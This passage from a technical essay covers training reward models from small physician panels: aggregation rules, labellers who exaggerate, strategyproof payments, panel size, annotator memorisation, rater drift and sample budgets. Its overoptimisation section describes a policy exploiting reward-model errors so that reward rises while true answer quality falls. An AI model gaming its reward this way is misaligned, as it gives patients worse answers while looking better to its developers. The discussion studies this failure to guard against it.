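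The size of the gaps is just as uncertain. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying a person's reward weights and the "temperature" (randomness) of their choices by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. A gap of 2.2 could therefore come from someone who cares a lot but chooses a little carelessly, or from someone who cares less but chooses carefully. As a result, averaging learned rewards gives more influence to groups that choose more consistently. If the two dissenters picked the long answer 999 times in 1,000, their gap would be 6.9. The size-weighted average would then rank the long answer above the short one, 1.73 to 1.65, even though six physicians still prefer the short one.

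*The Missing Coefficients* fixes the scale by requiring each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Fitted weights of 1.5 for clarity and 0.5 for completeness become 0.75 and 0.25, with a temperature of 0.5. Fitted weights of 3 and 1 give the same priorities with a temperature of 0.25. This separates priorities from consistency, but it assumes that everyone cares the same amount in total.

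Asking for scores instead of comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because people use the same scale differently (*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, 2022; *PEBS*, 2026). *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* suggests that shared reference examples might work in machine translation, where a translation can be correct or incorrect. Even if the eight physicians agreed to score a dangerous answer 0, they would still disagree about which answer deserves 100.

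Developers can also rescale the rewards during training. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two automatic rewards and found that one of them dominated the training signal roughly tenfold because of its scale. The remedy was to normalise each reward separately over the G answers sampled for a prompt:

$$\hat R_k(g) = \frac{R_k(g)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\delta}$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k over those answers, and δ is a small constant. Dividing by σ_k is a problem for groups of physicians because it removes information about how strongly each group prefers one answer to another. If the six hardly care which answer a patient gets and the two think one answer is negligent, the differences in reward still become equally large for both groups.

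*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead compares each group's reward with the highest that group could have had. In the table of rewards, the compromise gives each group 68% of its highest reward, while the long answer with a recommendation gives the group of six 45% and the group of two 95%. Multiplying all of one group's rewards by ten wouldn't change these percentages, but adding the same amount to each reward would.

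Park and colleagues also mention Nash's bargaining rule, which scores an answer by subtracting each group's lowest reward from its reward for that answer, then multiplying the results. If each group counts once, the compromise wins with 2.25 against 2.10 for the long answer with a recommendation. Neither rescaling a group's rewards nor adding a constant to them can change this order. But adding a dangerous answer that no physician would choose, with a reward of −3 for both groups, lowers each group's lowest reward to −3. The scores become 20.25 for the compromise and 20.40 for the long answer with a recommendation, so every patient now gets the long answer.

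### Experts who overstate their preferences

An expert who knows how the developer will combine the judgements may be able to get a better result by exaggerating. In an example from Park and colleagues, each labeller reports a probability for each of two answers. A minimum-based rule takes the lowest probability given to each answer, then rescales the two to add up to one. Suppose seven physicians give the long answer 0.2 and the short answer 0.8, while the eighth gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the group result for the long answer is 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

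If the eighth physician reports 13/15 (about 0.87) instead of 0.6, the lowest value for the short answer falls to 2/15. The result for the long answer becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 2/15) = 0.6, which is what she wanted, no matter how many colleagues disagree. Under a plain average, the same exaggeration would have moved the result only from 0.25 to 0.28. Max-min protects small groups by giving weight to whoever is worst off, so it also rewards people for appearing worse off than they are.

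Park and colleagues propose payments based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each labeller pays for the harm that their report does to the others:

$$c_i = \sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j, \text{result}) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{j\ne i} d(P_j, p)$$

The function d measures the distance between labeller j's report P_j and a group result. The first sum is the total distance between the actual result and the other labellers' reports, and the second is the smallest that total could have been without labeller i. The group result must minimise the total distance from all the reports. If d is a KL divergence, this means averaging the physicians' log-odds. If the eighth physician honestly reports 0.6, the result is then 0.238 and she pays 0.031. Reporting 13/15 would move the result to 0.273, which is worth 0.051 to her, but it would raise her payment by 0.077, so she does better by reporting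 honestly.

The arithmetic assumes that she values the result in the same units as the payment. A physician who believes patients' lives are at stake might pay and exaggerate anyway. The scheme also charges honest dissenters more. Each of the seven who agree pays less than 0.001, so the dissenter pays more than 40 times as much for reporting truthfully. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most current training does not charge labellers this way, and suggest that a government could do so through taxes or a large AI company through its payments to labellers. Specialists who can earn hundreds of dollars an hour elsewhere might decline to take part.

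Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call payments often impractical and look for a method that works without them. They prove that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can sometimes do better by being dishonest. They show that another method, which maximises average welfare, lets one strategic labeller make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers. The proof uses a theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options.

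Their alternative estimates each labeller's reward weights and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If six physicians put a weight of 2.2 on brevity and two put −2.2, the median is 2.2, and it stays there if the two report −20. It would also stay there if the two left the panel, so this protection against manipulation also removes the minority's influence. The method is only approximately strategyproof. Its guarantee needs extra assumptions and improves with the number of labellers, and eight is very few.

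### Matching a new person to a reward

A developer who keeps separate rewards has to find out which one suits each new user or physician. Park and colleagues freeze the shared features and fit only the new person's weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer on many people's choices, then put a few of the new person's choices in its input and have it predict their next choice, so no weights have to be fitted for that person.

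They argue that choices alone aren't enough, because a choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Response time can help, since people usually decide faster when the difference is large. In the standard model of such decisions, with z as +1 or −1 for the two choices and t as the response time in suitable units,

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } z}{\text{average of } t}$$

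They tested this on 42 people who had each made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods. The table shows how often GPT-2 predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

| Judgements supplied | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In simulations with a new type of person, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. For types like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.5%.

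*The Missing Coefficients* shows that choice probabilities determine a person's weights if the compared pairs vary enough. Sun and colleagues' description of adaptation from choices alone as "fundamentally impossible" is therefore too strong. Their proof shows only that a single-layer transformer with linear attention can't do it. Response times would be difficult to use with physicians, because a long answer takes longer to read whatever the physician thinks of it, and a phone call can interrupt any judgement. Sun and colleagues also note that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

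If the developer uses patients' judgements to choose which policy each patient gets, it should offer only policies whose medical content has passed the same checks. Patients can judge how much detail they want, but their preference for a particular dose is not a reason to recommend it.

### Should a minority of experts have its own reward?

The argument for training a separate policy on the two dissenters' reward needs four premises.

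1. The dissenters have different priorities, and are not mistaken or out of date.
2. Evidence cannot settle whose priorities should decide the answer.
3. Some patients would be better off with the dissenters' policy than with any policy that everyone shares.
4. The benefit is worth the cost and the risk of a second policy.

The first premise fails more easily than a clean cluster suggests. Inconsistent judgements can be mistaken for different values, and they can also change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small groups of annotators, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent annotators, and on 11 when they kept only the less consistent. Even consistent dissent can have very different causes, and the comparisons could be identical in each case. The two physicians might think patients should choose their own treatment. They might rely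 on a trial that later trials have contradicted. Or they might have noticed something their field will accept in ten years, as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren did in the 1980s when they blamed a bacterium for ulcers that most doctors attributed to stress and acid.

Showing the physicians the current evidence will often identify those who are out of date. It won't distinguish a physician whose view is correct but not yet supported by the evidence from one who is stubbornly wrong, since neither will change their mind. Only new evidence about patients can do that, and training a reward model on more of the physicians' choices doesn't provide any.

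The second premise holds only for disagreements that remain when everyone accepts the same facts. If the dispute is about whether the tablets work, evidence can settle it, and a separate reward for each group would give some patients worse advice because of which group's policy they got.

The third premise depends on which answers are available. The compromise in the table gives the dissenters 1.5 of a possible 2.2, so a separate policy adds at most 0.7, if differences on their reward scale are meaningful. Without a good compromise, a separate policy could add the full 2.2. These rewards come from physicians, and patients may rank the answers differently. As for the fourth premise, a second policy needs its own validation, and its reward would be based on only 200 comparisons by two people, which makes overoptimisation more likely.

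The case for deferring to the professional consensus is strongest on questions of fact. If each physician is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a split of six to two favours the majority by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. A policy also has more reason to defer than a physician, who examines the patient and answers for the result, because it can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people it cannot examine. But if the six physicians learned their view from one guideline and the two learned theirs from another, there are only two independent opinions, and the odds fall to even.

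The odds don't apply to questions of priority, such as how much patients should decide, because agreement among six physicians doesn't make their answer true for the patients of the other two. The case for preserving the split is strongest on these questions. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging disadvantages minorities when the objective is built, and that later corrections treat only the symptoms. Its evidence comes from controlled data and fixed clusters, but its point about timing is sound, because nobody can recover a minority's view from a pooled reward once the developer has discarded the record of who chose what.

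Keeping that record takes little work and doesn't commit the developer to a second policy. When the groups have stable differences in priorities, offering patients both kinds of answer is usually better than imposing either group's choice on everyone. The system should follow the best current evidence when the dispute is about facts, and tell patients where that evidence is weak. If a later trial shows that the two dissenters were right, the developer can correct the training data, and patients won't have been given untested advice in the meantime.

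## What goes wrong when the experts are few

A small panel can miss views that many physicians hold. If the developer had recruited eight different physicians, the group that prefers long answers might have had three members, or none. Each member of a small panel also supplies a large share of the data, so their habits and mistakes can be mistaken for the standards of the profession. And a reward model trained on few comparisons has more errors for a policy to exploit.

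### Views that nobody on the panel holds

Suppose a quarter of all physicians prefer long answers and the developer recruits a panel of n physicians at random. The chance that nobody on the panel prefers long answers is 0.75ⁿ.

| Panel size | Nobody holds the view | At most one person holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 63% |
| 8 | 10% | 37% |
| 18 | 0.6% | 4% |

Having only one expert with a given view in the sample is not much better than having none. If only one physician prefers long answers, her comparisons can't show whether a quarter of her profession shares that preference or she alone holds it. For a 95% chance of including at least two physicians who hold a view, the developer needs 18 physicians if a quarter of the field holds it, and 46 if a tenth does.

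A small panel also gives a poor estimate of how common a view is. If two of eight experts dissent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession that agrees with them runs from 3% to 65%. A developer who weights each group's reward by its share of the panel could therefore get the weights badly wrong.

Researchers sometimes exclude an expert who disagrees with the others. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, asked six medical experts to judge whether AI answers to exam questions were correct. They measured agreement on 15 control items, excluded one expert as an outlier, along with 184 labels, and report a kappa of 0.921 for the remaining five. The questions had official answers, so the excluded expert may well have been careless. If experts were judging priorities instead, the same procedure could remove the only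 person with a minority view, and the higher kappa would make the data look better.

Recruiting more physicians helps only if their views are reasonably independent. Buckley and colleagues note that small panels often come from a single institution or specialty. If eight physicians come from two hospitals and those at the same hospital always agree, the panel is equivalent to two independent physicians, and the chance of missing the view rises from 10% to 56%. The developer can also ask panel members which rejected answers their colleagues elsewhere would defend. This may reveal a missing view, but it doesn't supply comparisons from anyone who holds it.

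### Learning the experts instead of the task

Each physician on a panel of eight supplies an eighth of the data. If one of them likes bullet points, the reward model can lower its training loss by treating bullet points as a sign of quality. Testing the model on new cases won't expose the mistake if the same eight physicians judge those cases too.

The best-known evidence for this problem comes from language-understanding datasets rather than reward models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowd workers wrote the questions or sentences. Giving the language model BERT the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although one of the three gains could be chance. BERT could also identify many of the most prolific writers from the text alone. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA,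 a set of science questions, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 means no errors.

They then trained BERT without the examples of five less prolific writers and tested it on those examples. They did this with five such groups in each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The largest drop was measured on fewer than 50 questions, but all five groups showed a large drop. On the biggest dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy fell by no more than five points for any group.

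Some writers might simply have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training set. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model's unfamiliarity with the writer caused much of the difficulty. These people wrote the text that the model had to classify, so the finding applies most directly to experts who write rubrics, critiques or example answers, and less directly to a physician who only picks one of two AI answers.

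Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence for reward models themselves. They trained the same reward model, with one billion parameters, on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the subsets, and they kept each user's data together when splitting. They measured memorisation as

$$\text{average } P(\text{recorded choice} \mid \text{pair in training}) - \text{average } P(\text{recorded choice} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

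If the model gives a choice a probability of 0.9 after training on it and 0.5 otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.4.

The two datasets, PRISM and Community, contain choices by about 1,400 and 770 ordinary users respectively. In PRISM, where 21 AI models wrote the answers, the best predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two answers being compared. The reward models had learned to favour some models' style and memorised the cases where a user preferred the other answer. In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorise this trait through the users' prompts and choices. The group's choices may also have been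 harder to predict from other people's. Either way, a difference between recruitment waves affected the reward models even though Community had almost 100 times as many people as a panel of eight.

The reward models also memorised the wrong comparisons. They improved most on pairs where the user strongly preferred one answer, and less on close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would improve more on the close calls, because it should be able to predict the obvious choices without having seen them.

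Buckley and colleagues designed their grading model, PrecepTron, to learn a particular panel's standards. They divided their data by case, so the same 11 physicians supplied scores for both training and testing. The results therefore don't show how well the model would predict a twelfth physician's scores. They suggest that rater preferences could be "swapped out". For example, a researcher could retrain the grader on scores from specialists instead of generalists, or from local physicians instead of a national panel, and see whether a published conclusion still holds. This check would be useful, but so far it is only a proposal. When they reproduced the main findings of five studies, they used graders trained on the original panels' standards.

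If scores on a few dozen cases can replace one panel's standards with another's, as proposed, the choice of panel largely decides what counts as a good answer. A developer could try several panels and report the most favourable result. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its panel's biases, and that reproducing a study with it doesn't independently check the clinical judgements in that study.

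*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, shows how a validation result can depend on the panel. Medical experts and an AI judge scored 45 answers in each of three languages on a five-point scale. The judge was within one point of the experts on 95.6% of the Thai answers, 88.9% of the Chinese and 64.4% of the Japanese. Its average score was nearly the same in all three languages (3.85, 3.92 and 3.93), while the experts' average was 3.84 for Thai, 4.36 for Chinese and 4.68 for Japanese. The judge may be worse at Japanese and have missed what was good about those answers, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Each language had its own experts, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

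Geva and colleagues recommend testing on annotators who supplied no training data. With eight physicians, the developer can leave out one at a time, as when testing clusters on someone new. This test has the same weakness as the cluster test. The model may fail on a dissenter simply because only one other physician in the training data shares her view.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

Agreement between experts is good evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. If eight physicians each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of one another, all eight will be wrong on about three questions in a million. But if they all learned an answer from the same guideline and the guideline is wrong, they will all give the same wrong answer.

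More experts with the same training add little. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, averaging the judgements of n experts leaves this share of one expert's error variance:

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}$$

With ρ at 0.3, eight experts leave 39%, about the same as 2.6 independent experts would. An unlimited number would still leave 30%.

High agreement can also come from a shared answer key. Lasik and colleagues' experts had the official answer in front of them, so their kappa of 0.921 mostly measures how consistently they compared answers with the key. The experts also rejected 167 of 1,200 items because the question was unclear or invalid, sometimes because it was out of date. They could only reject items they recognised as faulty, so if all six had learned the same outdated fact, they would have kept the item and agreed on it.

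The way an answer is written can also push experts in the same direction. A senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which Lasik and colleagues' experts disagreed with an AI judge. Language problems, including poor Polish and incorrect medical terms, were a major cause of the disagreement. A misused term can be a real medical error, but the experts were judging whether the answer was correct, so clumsy language may have made sound content look wrong. The study doesn't measure the more dangerous case, in which a fluent, confident answer hides a mistake.

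A developer can use the panel to test whether polished writing misleads physicians. The developer takes answers with known errors and writes a plain and a polished version of each. Each physician sees only one version of a given answer, and half of them see the polished one. If they catch fewer errors in the polished versions, style is misleading them. The test covers only errors the developer knows about. For errors that the whole panel shares, the developer needs evidence from outside it, such as recent trials, patients' outcomes or physicians who trained in a different system.

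### Standards that drift

Physicians can also change how they judge during the project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. The reward model would then learn an average over rested and strained judgements:

$$\bar p(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{average over states } s \text{ of } p_s(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

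Suppose physicians pick the short answer 60% of the time when rested and 80% of the time at the end of a long session. If half the labels come from tired physicians, the short answer wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns an advantage of 0.85 for it instead of 0.41. Recruiting more physicians under the same conditions wouldn't change this. Agreement between them wouldn't reveal it either, and could rise as they all came to favour the short answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests but report no data, so the argument is still a hypothesis. They also note that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, with less on people who compare answers.

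Changes in judgement over a few days are easier to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. People with stable preferences who chose the other answer by mistake 20% of the time would produce the same rate (0.8² + 0.2²), so the result doesn't require their preferences to have changed. The paper doesn't describe the participants as experts, and with 75 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 78%.

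A developer can tell drift from slips by looking at the direction of the changes. Suppose physicians reverse 24 of 75 choices. If 12 of the reversals favour the short answer and 12 the long one, slips are enough to explain them. If 20 favour the short answer, the panel's standard has probably moved.

Shorter sessions and a random order of cases reduce the effect of fatigue. Repeating comparisons throughout the project helps to detect drift, but it can't show which judgement was better. A physician may choose differently after 80 cases because she is tired or because she has learned what to look for. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that available datasets often include timestamps but usually lack information on time spent, breaks and workload, so the developer should record these too.

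*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the inconsistency by testing its models only on comparisons where people had a strong preference. This makes the test less noisy, but it could hide a preference type whose members slightly prefer long answers. Their individual choices might be unreliable even though the tendency is stable over 50 cases.

### Overoptimisation

Errors in a reward model matter more once a policy starts searching for high scores. Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's error is independent and follows the same distribution. If the developer generates 100 outputs and picks the one with the highest reward, its reward will be about 3.5 above average. Half the variation in reward comes from error, so on average half of this lead does too:

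$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\text{apparent gain}} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here σ_u and σ_e are the standard deviations of true quality and of the error. The chosen output's true quality is only 1.8 above average. With a perfect reward model, it would have been 2.5 above average.

In this example, a longer search still improves the result, though quality rises less than the reward does. A longer search makes the result worse when the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 lists twenty treatment options. No comparison included such an answer, but the two dissenters liked having options, so their reward model gives it a reward of 7 even though its true quality is −3.

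| Outputs to choose from | Reward of the chosen output | Its true quality | True quality if no answer were overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | −1.1 | 2.3 |

In overoptimisation, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it trains the policy to produce overrated answers more often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk credit a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues with showing that optimising an imperfect learned reward can lower true performance, and with deriving scaling laws for the effect. Rafailov and colleagues later found similar failures in methods that fit the policy directly to preferences.

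High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule this out. Liu and colleagues explain that training changes which outputs the policy produces, so the policy may come to favour answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Comparisons from a small panel leave more of these answers uncovered. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance when judging unseen pairs, and a policy might exploit such cues.

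Liu and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is an ensemble, which averages the rewards of several models. The second subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where s measures how uncertain the reward is and λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer can use the spread of the ensemble's scores as s. Suppose one answer has an average reward of 3.0 with a spread of 0.2, and another has 4.0 with a spread of 1.5. With λ at 1, the first wins by 2.8 to 2.5.

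Both remedies work less well when all the models learn from the same few comparisons. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five models removes only 16% of the error variance. In the example with 100 outputs, that would raise the real share of the apparent gain from 50% to 54%. The uncertainty penalty fails if every model has learned that more options are better, because they will all score the list of twenty options highly. It can also steer the policy away from a good answer just because the answer is unusual. Liu and colleagues' survey explains these methods but doesn't measure how much they help with small panels.

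A more direct remedy is to pause training and show the physicians some of the highest-scoring answers. If they reject the list of twenty options, the reward model can learn something missing from the original comparisons. But the developer has to repeat this as the policy changes, and each round takes more of the experts' time.

### Why splitting the panel can make this worse

Each cluster's reward model learns from fewer comparisons than the pooled model. As a rough rule, a model's error variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Suppose each of the eight physicians has made 100 comparisons, and the pooled model's error variance is a quarter of the variance in true quality. The two dissenters' model has only 200 comparisons, so its error variance is four times as large and equals the variance in true quality. If the developer uses this model to pick the best of 100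 answers, the dissenters get a true gain of 1.8.

The pooled reward is more precise, but it doesn't represent exactly what the dissenters want. Let ρ now be the correlation between the dissenters' true reward and the reward the pooled model would learn from unlimited data. If everything follows a normal distribution, picking the best of 100 answers by the pooled reward gives the dissenters a gain of

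$$2.5 \times \rho \times \sqrt{0.8}$$

The 0.8 is the share of the variance in the pooled model's scores that isn't error. The dissenters' gain from the pooled reward is 2.0 if ρ is 0.9, which is more than they get from their own reward, and 1.3 if ρ is 0.6, which is less. The two rewards do equally well at a correlation of 0.79. With ten times as many comparisons from everyone, the break-even point would be 0.97, and a separate reward would be worth having even for a small difference in preferences.

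Two other papers support the idea that more flexible models need more data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* shows that if all users have the same preferences, a model that can tell them apart has no advantage and may need more examples. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares an ordinary reward model with one that learns every pair of responses separately. With ten responses to a prompt, the ordinary model can use nine pairs to estimate the reward of each response. The flexible model has to estimate each of the 45 pairs from that pair's labels alone, which can make it easier to exploit, according to the paper. The example is simplified and doesn't involve clusters, but splitting a panel into clusters also leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

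*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that pooled rewards are easier to exploit than personalized ones. It points out that a pooled model can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, and claims that averaging inconsistent judgements creates spurious patterns. This is plausible for an evenly divided panel. If four physicians prefer short answers and four prefer long ones, length cancels out, and a minor feature such as formatting could decide which answer scores higher. But the argument covers only the conflict between experts, not the extra error from having fewer comparisons per reward. For a minority of two physicians with 100 comparisons each, that error could easily be the bigger problem.

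### How to spend 800 labels

A developer who can afford 800 labels has to decide how many physicians should supply them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives a bound on how far a reward model's loss on the training labels can be from its average loss across the whole population. With m raters who supply n labels each, the difference is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

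with probability 1 − δ, for a given reward model and with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's labels, and V_between how much the average loss varies between people. More labels per person reduce only the first term.

If V_within is 0.05, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, eight raters with 100 labels each give a bound of 0.34, and unlimited labels from the same eight would hardly lower it. Eighty raters with ten labels each give a bound of 0.06. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different randomly chosen person.

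Going that far has two drawbacks: clustering needs several labels from each person, and every new physician takes time to recruit and instruct. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about placing a physician (known types, 70% consistency, one discriminating comparison in five) and adds an hour of instruction per physician at $200 an hour. At ten minutes per comparison, the 800 labels cost another $26,700 in every row.

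| Physicians | Labels each | At most one holds a view that a quarter of the field shares | Chance of misplacing a physician | Cost of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 37% | 3% | $1,600 |
| 16 | 50 | 6% | 10% | $3,200 |
| 32 | 25 | 0.1% | 16% | $6,400 |
| 160 | 5 | under 0.1% | 30% | $32,000 |

Going from 8 physicians to 16 greatly reduces the risk of missing a view and has little downside. Beyond 32, adding more barely reduces that risk, and the developer knows too little about each physician to group them.

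A larger panel may also need a different kind of reward model. In the *PrefMoE* experiments, when the same number of comparisons came from more annotators, the robots' performance fell with three competing methods, including one that filters out corrupted labels. It stayed about the same with PrefMoE, which blends several scorers. PrefMoE and the method that declined most did about equally well with 10 annotators, but PrefMoE was clearly ahead with 100.

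The developer next has to decide how many physicians should judge each case. With 250 judgements, they can cover 250 cases once or 50 cases five times, two of the designs that *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) simulates. If each physician picks the better answer 80% of the time, a single label carries at most 0.28 bits of information about which answer is better. A majority of five is right 94% of the time and carries 0.68 bits. The 250 single labels therefore carry about 70 bits in total, and the 50 majority labels only 34. Single labels are better for training a pooled reward model, but the developer needs several physicians to judge the same cases in order to compare physicians with one another and get a reliable test set. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about AI agents and privacy, averages 2.47 annotators per training prompt and 3.35 per test prompt.

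The developer could also get more out of each label. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests that when labels are scarce, annotators should pick the best of N outputs so that each training comparison has a stronger winner. Finding the best of eight answers takes seven pairwise comparisons. The paper's upper limit of log₂ N, rounded up, would give three, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Picking the best may be quick with images, the paper's example, but a physician who needs five minutes per answer would spend 40 minutes just reading all eight.

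Active learning chooses comparisons that should teach the reward model the most. For a single feature on which two answers differ by d, the information in a comparison is

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where p is the predicted probability that the expert picks the first answer. A comparison with p at 0.5 is worth about five times as much as one with p at 0.95. The method isn't always better than choosing at random. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which used simulated labels on 12 robot and navigation tasks, an active method matched or beat the other methods on most tasks but did very badly on two. As a result, its overall results looked worse than those of the same method with randomly chosen comparisons.

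A divided panel also makes active learning harder. A pooled model predicts a probability near 0.5 both when it lacks data and when the physicians are evenly split. In the second case, more labels won't make the choice more predictable, though they can help identify the groups. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that choose which expert to ask, often by estimating how reliably each follows a common reward. On a question where priorities differ, such a method could treat the two dissenters as unreliable and stop asking them. The developer should therefore choose some comparisons at random and give every physician a minimum number.

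Finally, the developer should save part of the budget for physicians who had no role in training. Suppose 160 of the 800 labels go to comparing the new policy's answers with the old one's, and the new policy wins 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between physicians. The standard error of the measured win rate is 8.4 points with four fresh physicians and 6.5 with eight, so even with eight, a result of 60% wouldn't clearly differ from 50%. Only about two of the eight would probably share the dissenters' view, which makes a policy trained on the dissenters' reward much harder to test. And if the fresh physicians had the same medical training as the panel, they would probably miss the same errors.

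The other 640 labels could come from 16 physicians who each judge 40 comparisons. If all the physicians share 30 of these comparisons, and 15 of them distinguish between the types, the developer has a 5% chance of assigning any one physician to the wrong type. But the training data would then contain only 190 different comparisons, so the reward model would have to learn what makes a medical answer good mostly from general preference data.
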